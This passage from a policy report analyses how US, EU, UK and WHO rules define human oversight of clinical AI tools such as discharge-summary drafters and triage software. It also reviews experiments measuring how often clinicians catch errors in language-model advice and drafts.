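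The definition of a predictive tool was broad enough to include a language model that recommends a diagnosis, and the requirement applied whether or not the FDA considered the tool a device. But ONC's *Decision Support Interventions* explains that the requirement applied only to tools that a developer supplied as part of its certified product. A hospital that bought a separate chatbot from another company had no right to the 31 attributes.

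### What the final rule removes and keeps

On October 26, 2026, ONC released a final rule, HTI-5, that abolishes the requirement. The Government Accountability Office's report on the rule, *Department of Health and Human Services*, lists its effective date as December 28, 2026, although a few of its amendments take effect on January 1, 2027. Developers of certified software therefore still have to provide the attributes in early December.

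Under the changed rules on predictive tools, developers no longer have to display the source attributes, keep them up to date, or carry out the risk management that certification used to require, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

ONC kept more of the rest of the certification programme than it first proposed. In December 2025 it planned to remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven. The final rule removes 14, revises seven and leaves 39 unchanged. The remaining criteria include the core requirements on privacy and security and the baseline requirements on usability and quality management. The decision-support criterion is one of the seven revised, and it stays in the programme without the model card. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that ONC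 also postponed its decisions on information blocking (obstructing access to health data), so the existing rules stay in place.

### The case for removal and the objections

In its proposal, ONC argued that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use source attributes. It said it knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had ever opened one, and that the expected benefits had not appeared. It also pointed out that technology companies selling similar AI outside the certification programme faced no such requirement, and it expected removing the requirement to encourage innovation. In the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC says developers will have more time to support providers' specific technological needs. The department estimates savings of $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year, but this covers the whole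 rule, so it doesn't show what the model cards cost.

The EHR Association (2026), a trade group for developers of health record software, welcomed several of ONC's changes while still studying the rule. Most of those who commented on the model card opposed removing it. Nonalgorithmic reports that some of them argued its main readers had always been the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software, rather than clinicians at the bedside.

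The California Department of Justice (2026) made the most detailed case against removal, in a letter signed by Attorney General Rob Bonta. In 2022 the department had begun asking hospitals how they dealt with racial and ethnic bias in commercial decision tools. Many replied that they knew little about how a tool worked, because the seller treated the details as proprietary, and that they relied on the seller's assurance that it was unbiased. The department argued that if clinicians find model cards hard to use, ONC should improve the cards. It also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important.

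That survey doesn't rebut ONC's strongest point, since people can value information they never look up. The hospitals' replies are better evidence because they show that buyers lacked information they needed. But the office began collecting those replies before the 31 attributes existed, so they can't show whether the attributes solved the problem.

The letter's main example suggests how a model card could help. In 2019, researchers reported in *Science* that a widely used tool for finding patients who needed extra care was much less likely to select Black patients. It used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need, and Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care. A buyer who knew that the tool predicted costs would have had a reason to test it for this problem. A card would probably have been less useful for another of the letter's examples,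 in which two language models recommended medication for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder when the case description omitted the patient's race, but not when it included it. To find that, someone has to run the same case with and without the patient's race.

ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for federal rules against discrimination. But the FDA does not regulate exempt software because it assumes clinicians can review the basis for the software's recommendations. Much of the information it wants them to see, such as the intended patients, data and validation results, resembles the source attributes. The two agencies have therefore made opposite assumptions about whether clinicians can use this information. If ONC is right that they don't have the time or knowledge to do so, the FDA's exemption depends on a review that seldom takes place.

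Decision-support software must still meet the fourth criterion to stay exempt from device review, so Nonalgorithmic slightly overstates the change when it concludes that only the nondiscrimination rule now sets a federal minimum for tools outside that review. However, a developer can decide for itself that its product qualifies, and no agency checks the explanation before sale. The nondiscrimination rule, under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, requires healthcare providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use factors such as race, sex, age or disability. The California letter argues that this will be much harder without model cards.

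Hospitals can still obtain the information by contract. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into purchase agreements, ask for them again with every model update, and monitor the tools themselves. A large hospital system can probably insist on such terms, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may have no one on staff who can assess a validation study.

### State laws that require a person to review

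State laws put duties on clinicians, healthcare organisations and insurers directly. Four of them show how differently legislators have defined human review.

| Law | In effect from | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | January 1, 2025 | A licensed or certified provider reads and reviews an AI-written message about a patient's health; otherwise the message must carry a disclaimer and explain how to contact a person |
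| California SB 1120 | January 1, 2025 | A physician or other qualified licensed professional makes any decision to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity |
| Texas SB 1188 | September 1, 2025 | A practitioner who uses AI to help with diagnosis or treatment reviews all records created with AI and tells patients about the use |
| Illinois Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act | August 2025 | A licensed professional reviews and approves any therapeutic recommendation or treatment plan that AI generates |

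AB 3030 lets a clinic either review a message drafted by a language model or disclose that AI generated it. Administrative messages such as appointment reminders are exempt. If a nurse reads and reviews a draft, the clinic can leave out the disclaimer, and the patient may never learn that a language model wrote the message. The statute sets no standard for how thorough the review must be. Since physicians can miss most of the errors in such drafts, a patient who receives a reviewed message without a disclaimer may trust it too much. A clinic that reviews its messages may also still break other California laws. The attorney general's letter warns that using generative AI to draft notes, messages or orders containing erroneous or misleading information could violate them.

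SB 1120, which covers health insurers, is more specific about the reviewer's task. The professional must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. An insurer's software can still approve a request without human review, because the law restricts only decisions that deny, delay or change care.

A Medicare pilot suggests how much clinician review can change an AI's decisions. The pilot used AI in prior authorisation, where providers ask for approval before giving a treatment, and the companies supplying the software earned part of their payment from savings on denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Nonalgorithmic reports that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the requests, so they reversed more than half of the AI's decisions not to approve, though the figures don't establish that the clinicians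 were right each time.

The Texas law requires both review and disclosure, so a practitioner who reviews the output must still tell patients about the AI. The review must follow the record-keeping standards of the Texas Medical Board, which regulates the state's doctors. The duty to review records is a condition for using AI in diagnosis or treatment recommendations, so it may not cover a physician who uses a language model only to draft a discharge summary. Even if the law did apply, the physician in the anticoagulant case could argue that he had complied, since he read the whole draft before signing it. A second Texas law, in effect since January 2026, requires providers to tell patients when they use AI in healthcare services or treatment more generally.

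Illinois goes beyond requiring review and bans some uses of AI in therapy. A licensed therapist may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions by itself or detect clients' emotions, even if the therapist reads everything afterwards. The therapist may use AI for administrative work and for tasks such as preparing notes, but must take full responsibility for the output, and needs the client's written consent if the AI records or transcribes a session. Companies may not offer AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Fines are up to $10,000 for each violation.

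To discourage state regulation of AI, President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so clinicians and insurers have to follow each of these laws unless a court blocks it, Congress overrides it or the state changes it.

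## What European, British and international rules require

European law places more duties directly on hospitals than American federal law does. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the developer (the "provider") of a high-risk product must design it so that people can oversee it, and the deployer, such as a hospital, must appoint people who are competent to oversee it. But these duties won't apply to medical devices until August 2028, and software that only drafts notes or summaries may never be covered. Data-protection law already applies to all of these products.

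### When clinical software counts as high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) describe how software becomes high-risk, either through product-safety law, which includes the EU's Medical Device Regulation, or through the list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the AI Act. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

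Software is a medical device if its developer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. Under Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, an independent assessor called a notified body must approve the device before sale, and this requirement makes an AI device high-risk under the AI Act.

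Under guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025), neither ordinary class I software nor a device that a hospital makes for its own use is high-risk. A hospital that built its own diagnostic tool around a general language model, and met device law's conditions for in-house devices, could therefore avoid duties it would have if it bought a similar product.

Under these rules, the symptom checker that gave a woman with a sudden headache a routine appointment would be high-risk. The tool that left the anticoagulant out of a discharge summary is harder to classify, because its developer would probably describe it as documentation software with no medical purpose. If regulators accepted that description, the tool would not be a medical device, and the high-risk duties would not apply.

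Annex III of the EU AI Act covers some software whether or not it is a medical device. It includes systems that rank emergency patients by urgency, help public authorities decide who is eligible for healthcare, or set health insurance prices. It does not include software that sorts incident reports. A developer can claim an exemption if its product performs only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, but not if the product profiles people. Software that ranks patients by analysing their health probably profiles them.

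### Dates and device rules after the Digital Omnibus

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Older accounts usually give start dates that no longer apply, August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for devices.

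| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Developers and deployers of any AI system must act to improve their staff's understanding of AI |
| August 2, 2026 | Developers of chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for medical devices |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

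An emergency triage tool can be both a medical device and an Annex III system. The regulation requires the tool's developer to follow the assessment procedure for devices but sets no separate start date for products in both categories, so it is safer to assume a start date of December 2027.

The Omnibus also weakened the one duty that already covers every scribe and summary tool. Deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". They must now take measures to support it, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

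Medical devices nearly left the Act's high-risk regime. Annex I lists product laws in two sections. Products in Section A must meet the high-risk requirements directly, while those in Section B mostly follow the rules of their own sector. Committees of the European Parliament proposed moving medical devices to Section B. Health Action International objected in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that devices would keep the high-risk label without any meaningful duties. Legislators ultimately moved only machinery, and devices stayed in Section A.

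That may not last, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed a separate revision of the device regulations that would make the same change. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, specific high-risk requirements would then apply to devices only if the Commission adopted a further act to impose them.

Even under the current text, the Commission has until August 2, 2027, to specify where device law already protects people equally well, and it may limit overlapping duties in those areas. This power covers the articles on information for users and on oversight by design, but not Article 26, which contains the deployer's duties.

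There is also a large exemption for older products. If a developer sells the first copy of a device before August 2028 and doesn't significantly change the design, later copies of the same model are exempt too. A private hospital could buy such a device in 2029 and have no Article 26 duties. Developers of products built on language models often replace the underlying model, so their exemption will depend largely on whether that counts as a significant change.

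### Information for users and oversight by design

The Omnibus did not alter the wording of the four articles that matter most for clinical review. Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer must supply instructions that cover:

- the intended purpose, and the accuracy that users can expect
- known circumstances in which the system could endanger health or safety
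- performance for particular groups of people, where appropriate
- the input data the system needs
- the measures for human oversight, and how to collect and read the logs

Much of this resembles the 31 source attributes that American regulators have just abolished. Article 13 does not prescribe measures of accuracy, so the developer of a summary tool could report how often the tool invents facts and give less attention to how often it omits real ones. The article also requires information that helps explain an output only "where applicable", which gives developers of language models considerable discretion over whether to provide it.

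A developer that builds on someone else's model may not have all these facts. Article 25 therefore requires the developer to agree in writing with the model's supplier on the information and technical access it needs. Suppliers of free, open-source software components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if they offer the model for free.

Article 14 covers human oversight. The developer must deliver the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

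- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

The last ability matters most for agents. If a clinician stops an agent halfway through entering a set of drug orders, the halt is safe only if the next nurse can't misread the chart. For a tool that drafts text, an override is easy to provide but protects patients less than it seems to. The physician in the anticoagulant case could have changed any line of the draft but did not know that one was missing.

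Article 14 names automation bias, which is unusual for a statute, but the duty it imposes is modest. A developer has to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency, and a training slide or an on-screen warning might arguably be enough. Overseers can know about a bias without resisting it, and Article 14 sets no minimum for the share of errors they should catch. Nor does it require anyone to check each medical output. It requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, and then it normally requires two people. Like the FDA's test for exempt software, Article 14 is mainly about what a product makes possible.

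### The hospital's duties and the patient's right to an explanation

Article 26 requires the deployer to use the system according to its instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article doesn't mention time, though support on a busy ward would mean little without it. A hospital that assigned oversight to junior staff who felt unable to contradict the system would struggle to show that they had authority.

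The hospital must also monitor the system, stop using it if it appears to pose a risk, and report serious incidents. It must keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, to the extent that the logs are under its control. Six months would be enough to investigate a stroke that occurred three weeks after discharge, but patients often bring claims much later, so a hospital has good reason to keep logs for longer. The system's logs may not show whether the reviewer opened the original notes.

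Article 86 gives people the right to ask the deployer of a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies only if the decision is based on the system's output and has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

However, the right covers only systems listed in Annex III, and most medical devices are high-risk because of device law. A patient whom a triage system placed at the back of an emergency department's queue could ask the hospital why, but a cancer patient whose oncologist followed a device's treatment recommendation could not use Article 86 unless the device also appeared in Annex III. Patients may not even be told that such a device was used, because Article 26 requires deployers to tell people about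 high-risk systems that help to make decisions about them only if those systems are in Annex III.

Article 86 has applied since August 2026, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so patients probably can't use the article before then.

### What data-protection law adds

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers patients' data whether or not the software is a medical device. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are narrow for decisions that use health data. Either the person must have given explicit consent or a law must allow the decision for reasons of substantial public interest, and both cases require safeguards.

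A hospital can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having someone just click "approve". In guidelines endorsed in 2018, the EU's data-protection authorities say that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score. The German company SCHUFA had scored how likely a woman was to repay her debts, and a bank refused her a loan after receiving the score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. Accepting that argument would have left a gap in the law, because the bank would have made the only decision without knowing how SCHUFA calculated the score.

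A language model might score incoming patient messages by urgency, with nurses answering them in that order. If a message about chest pain is ranked last, no person has decided that it can wait. On the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, the score itself could count as the decision, even if a nurse eventually reads every message. But that case was about a contract, and it is uncertain whether the Court would treat a clinical queue the same way.

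In 2025 the Court ruled on what explanation people can demand after a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. It held that she was entitled to learn, in concise and intelligible form, which procedure and principles had actually been applied to her data to reach the result. Dun & Bradstreet might satisfy this by showing how far different data would have changed the result, but not by handing over a complex formula. If it claimed that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to a regulator or a court, which would weigh the customer's interest against the company's.

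This is helpful for language models because a hospital can show how different facts would have changed an output even if it cannot interpret the model's computation. It could rerun the triage tool with one fact changed and tell the patient that she would have been ranked as urgent if the record had said that her pain peaked within seconds. It would need to repeat the test several times, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Such a test shows that a fact mattered, but it explains much less than the full procedure.

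The right is also much less useful to a patient whose doctor genuinely considered the model's suggestion before following it, because the ruling concerned automated decisions under Article 22.

### The United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act does not apply in England, Scotland or Wales. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices there, and its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) explains which scribes count as devices. A scribe is a device if it suggests diagnoses or orders tests by itself. It is not a device if it only transcribes or summarises a consultation, suggests clinical codes for conditions mentioned aloud, or drafts a letter for a clinician to review.

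Whether software is a medical device depends on the purpose its manufacturer claims. If a company advertises that its scribe "guides diagnosis", the scribe is a device, even if it works identically to one that isn't. A disclaimer can't undo such a claim. The MHRA lists a tool that drafts discharge summaries from the patient's record, like the one in the anticoagulant case, as an example of a product that is not a device. It reasons that such a tool presents existing information and isn't meant to add any that would affect a clinical decision. That reasoning fits poorly when a summary contains an invented fact or omits a drug, because the error may change the clinician's decision.

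Doctors' organisations objected to the ruling. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* notes that suppliers previously had to register their scribes as class I devices to join the health service's list. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports criticism that the ruling relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have not been trained to assess. Registration alone would not have filled that gap, because manufacturers declare class I status themselves and no independent body checks the product first. Registration also seems to have been rare. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a review carried out in November 2025, identified 118 scribes on offer to British clinicians, of which only nine claimed class I status.

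For products that are not medical devices, the main safeguards come from the health service. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and make sure that users approve every output before anyone acts on it. It also tells them to audit a sample of notes regularly and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. The hazards it lists include missing information and automation bias.

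NHS England's separate advice for clinicians, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, is more specific. Clinicians must check the notes every time they use a scribe, soon enough for the review to be meaningful, and correct any mistakes before the text enters the record. They are accountable for its accuracy. They don't need explicit consent to use a scribe for a patient's own care, but they must tell the patient at the start and respect a refusal. The timing rule is sensible because, once the recordings are gone, a doctor reviewing twelve notes at the end of the day can check them only against memory.

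British data-protection law has moved away from the EU's. NHS England's guidance still cites Article 22, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with new articles that took effect in February 2026. They relax the limits on automated decisions in general but keep tight limits on those that use health data. The statute now defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". British courts don't have to follow the EU Court's SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings, which came after Brexit.

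Further changes may follow from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), which the MHRA set up to advise on a new framework. In September 2026 it recommended that new AI devices start under close supervision and earn fuller authorisation through their performance. It also recommended continuous monitoring of devices in use, a public way to search for safety problems, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that, under the proposals, contracts would specify which risk controls the manufacturer and the hospital each have to provide, so that front-line staff don't carry the whole burden. It also reports that some products that manufacturers now place in class I themselves might need outside scrutiny. None of these proposals is law, and the government has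 promised a formal response.

HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, reports in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) that it has opened an investigation into note-taking AI in hospitals.

### The World Health Organization

In January 2024 the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance on large multimodal models, which can take in several kinds of data, such as text and images, and produce outputs of a different kind from the input. The guidance is not legally binding, but it is useful to countries that have no AI law.

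The WHO divides responsibility among those who develop a general model, those who turn it into a health product and those who deploy it. It warns that clinicians may overlook errors they would otherwise have caught, or improperly delegate difficult choices to a model. It advises governments to assign an agency to assess and approve models for healthcare, and to require independent audits after release when organisations use a model on a large scale. The auditors should publish their results, broken down by characteristics such as age, race and disability.

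The WHO also wants laws that protect dignity, autonomy and privacy to apply to every model used in healthcare, whatever its level of risk. Most of the AI Act's duties apply only to systems classified as high-risk, so those duties don't cover a discharge summary tool that falls outside that classification.

### What "oversight" obliges a person to do

| Rules | Who has the duty | What a person has to do |
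|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developer and deployer | Trained staff must be able to understand, question, override and stop the system; nobody has to check every medical output |
| GDPR and UK data-protection law | The organisation responsible for the data | Someone must take a real part in a significant decision, unless an exception applies |
| NHS England's scribe guidance | Clinician and organisation | The clinician checks and corrects every note; the organisation audits a selection |
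| WHO guidance | Governments, developers and deployers (advice only) | Clinicians keep control of medical decisions; independent auditors examine large deployments |

These rules would have different consequences for the physician who signed the discharge summary that omitted the anticoagulant. Data-protection law would probably cause him and the hospital little trouble, because he read the draft and was free to change it. If the AI Act's high-risk duties applied, the hospital would have to show that it had trained and supported him. NHS England's standard is the most demanding for him personally, because it makes the clinician accountable for the accuracy of the record. However, it does not specify whether checking a summary means reading the draft or comparing it with the full notes.

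## How often clinicians catch a model's errors

Rules that rely on human review depend on the reviewer noticing errors. Researchers test this by giving clinicians wrong advice or flawed drafts and counting the errors they don't correct. In two language-model experiments where this could be counted, physicians left about two-thirds of the errors uncorrected. Still, physicians with a model are often more accurate than physicians without one, so a low catch rate doesn't show that patients would be better off without the model.

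### Wrong advice and trained physicians

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan to test whether AI-trained physicians would still follow a language model's mistakes. Their preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), later appeared in NEJM AI. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on the capabilities of language models, prompt writing and evaluating output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult conventional resources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into three of the six.

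Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group a participant was in. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the evidence for and against each one, and for sensible next steps. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint. For the leading diagnosis alone, the adjusted gap was about 18 points.

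These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. They appear to cover all six cases, and both groups received sound advice in three of them. If the whole loss came from the other three, it averaged about 28 points in those cases. Also, only about 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors.

However, the trial compared wrong advice with right advice, and the control group also had the model. It therefore can't show whether physicians with a fallible model do worse than physicians with none. The summary of a talk by Qazi, *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, incorrectly describes the 14 points as a loss relative to unassisted physicians. The trial also included no untrained physicians. As Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, this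 means we can't tell whether training reduced the problem, although it did not prevent it.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals that also measured their unaided performance. In that study, correct AI advice made a right decision about ten times as likely, and wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below the unaided level.

### Flawed drafts

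Much of the review that hospitals now ask of clinicians is correcting drafts rather than making diagnoses. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, apparently the one that Fox and colleagues cite. Twenty primary care physicians each handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors.

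Twenty physicians each handled the same four flawed drafts and, on average, left two-thirds of them uncorrected. Each flawed draft was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four. In a survey, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

If clinicians caught one-third of dangerous errors, rather than the 40% in the earlier worked example, they would miss about 33 of the 50 in that example. The one-third rate is very rough, because it depends on how obvious four particular errors were to 20 people.

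Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, studied the narrative part of discharge summaries for 100 real admissions. Ten residents (doctors in specialist training) had ten minutes to read each patient's record, then three minutes to edit a pair of narratives, one by a physician and one by a language model, without knowing which was which. They changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the physicians'. Senior doctors who compared the edited versions rated the model's narratives as more complete but found more fabrications in them.

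The difference in fabrications was about one point on a ten-point scale, and overall quality was similar. The study doesn't report how many fabrications the drafts originally contained, so it doesn't provide a catch rate. But some remained after editing by a doctor who had just read the record and whose task included removing them.

Reports from live use are a poor substitute for such experiments, because the physicians who review the drafts often also count the errors. They did so in the scribe trial described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* and in the Stanford pilot. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that the Stanford physicians used the AI's text in 57% of 384 discharges. The safety figures come from the physicians' own feedback on 100 of the summaries. If they noticed only a third of the errors,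 the true number would be three times the reported one.

### Older evidence from mammography

Automation bias in medicine predates language models. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, but which the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

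In a smaller study, ten breast-screening readers in the British health service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. In the cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the median reader detected 71% of cancers unaided but only 39% with the AI switched on. This is the closest parallel in the research on images to the missing anticoagulant, because the AI left out a finding and showed nothing false. The readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that there was no cancer.

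Both studies used many more errors than a clinic would see, and no patient depended on the answers. They show that a model's wrong answers can mislead experts, but their percentages don't apply to routine screening, let alone to text from a language model.

### When assistance raises accuracy

The best evidence that clinicians can work well with AI also comes from breast screening. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading by two radiologists. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

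Language models have improved doctors' diagnoses in simulations. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients. In a randomly selected portion, a language-model assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of the others. The gain was smaller and statistically inconclusive when only the first diagnosis counted. The cases were deliberately difficult, the unassisted doctors could not look anything up, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

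The study also has a useful control for overreliance. The assistant generated suggestions in the background during the unassisted consultations, so the researchers could measure how often doctors reached the same wrong diagnosis without seeing it. This happened in 38.8% of the unassisted consultations where the assistant was wrong. When doctors could see the wrong suggestion, agreement rose to 55.8%. The 17-point difference suggests overreliance, but it could be chance (P = 0.09). More than half of the agreement would probably have occurred anyway, because the same case can mislead both a model and a doctor. Without such a control, researchers can mistake shared errors for automation bias.

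Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians in dermatology on exam-style questions. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from its sources and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered the questions without help, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look.

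The strongest sign that physicians don't simply copy a model comes from a randomised trial in real clinics, reported by Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. The trial tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist and writes a report with suggested diagnoses and tests. It included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. If the specialists had copied the reports, their notes on patients who used the chatbot should have differed from notes on patients who hadn't used it. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart (F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.57; P = 0.81). Separate comparisons of history-taking, examinations, diagnoses, tests and treatment plans also found no significant differences.

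Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence against direct adoption of the chatbot's text. It is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the researchers planted no errors, and a classifier that looks for general differences could easily miss a few cases in which a specialist accepted a wrong diagnosis. The specialists also spent only about 15 seconds on each report, so it may have had little influence partly because they hardly read it. That would be less reassuring if the report contained a fact they needed.

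### Why reviewers miss errors

Reviewers get little practice at finding rare errors. In the experiments, the researchers planted errors in half of the diagnostic cases, 30% of the later mammograms and 22% of the draft replies. In the Stanford pilot, one discharge draft in a hundred had the potential for moderate harm, so a physician who signs five a day would see such a draft about once a month. If reviewers also relax when nearly every draft is fine, they probably do worse in practice than in the experiments. None of the experiments varied the error rate to test this.

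Some faults are also invisible to anyone who sees one output at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis prediction tool from Epic before independent researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. They found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians using the tool could not calculate either figure from the patients in front of them.

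Time pressure makes checking worse. Subramanian and Rosner (2025), in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, suggest that ten minutes with an unfamiliar patient's record may have been too short for Small and colleagues' residents to detect subtle errors. The earlier figure of 580 sentences per hospital stay supports this, since reading them all would take about 23 minutes at ten words a sentence and 250 words a minute. But more time doesn't fully solve the problem, since the physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes for each short case and still followed wrong advice.

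Fluent writing may make readers less careful. In *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, Small told Becker's Hospital Review that clinicians need to know that AI can convince them its text is correct. His own study offers some support for this. The residents edited the model's narratives less even though they didn't know which ones it had written, so trust in AI can't explain the difference. Fluent writing could explain it, although the drafts may simply have needed fewer changes.

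How hard an output is to check may matter more than any of these. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to check. Sánchez argues that AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis because image results are easier to check. A radiologist can look at the region the software marked and decide within moments, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This explanation fits the results, but no trial has tested it directly. Correcting problems also takes time, and Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details in drafted replies can leave physicians with more editing to do.

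A partial check can also mislead. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether the passages shown with each answer supported it. When the model was wrong and the physician had started with the right answer, physicians who thought no passage supported the model kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one passage did kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the quality of the passages at random, so some of the questions where physicians saw support may have been more confusing to begin with.

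Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 study by Xu and colleagues in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, judged skin conditions with AI help. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale, while medical students deferred more to wrong answers. But physicians also deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own. A drafted summary or reply always puts reviewers in that position, because they see the text before they have thought about what it should contain.

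Clinicians can anchor on advice from a person as well as from a model. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. A consultant who signs a junior colleague's summary may therefore make much the same mistake.

### Whether review can make an accurate system worse

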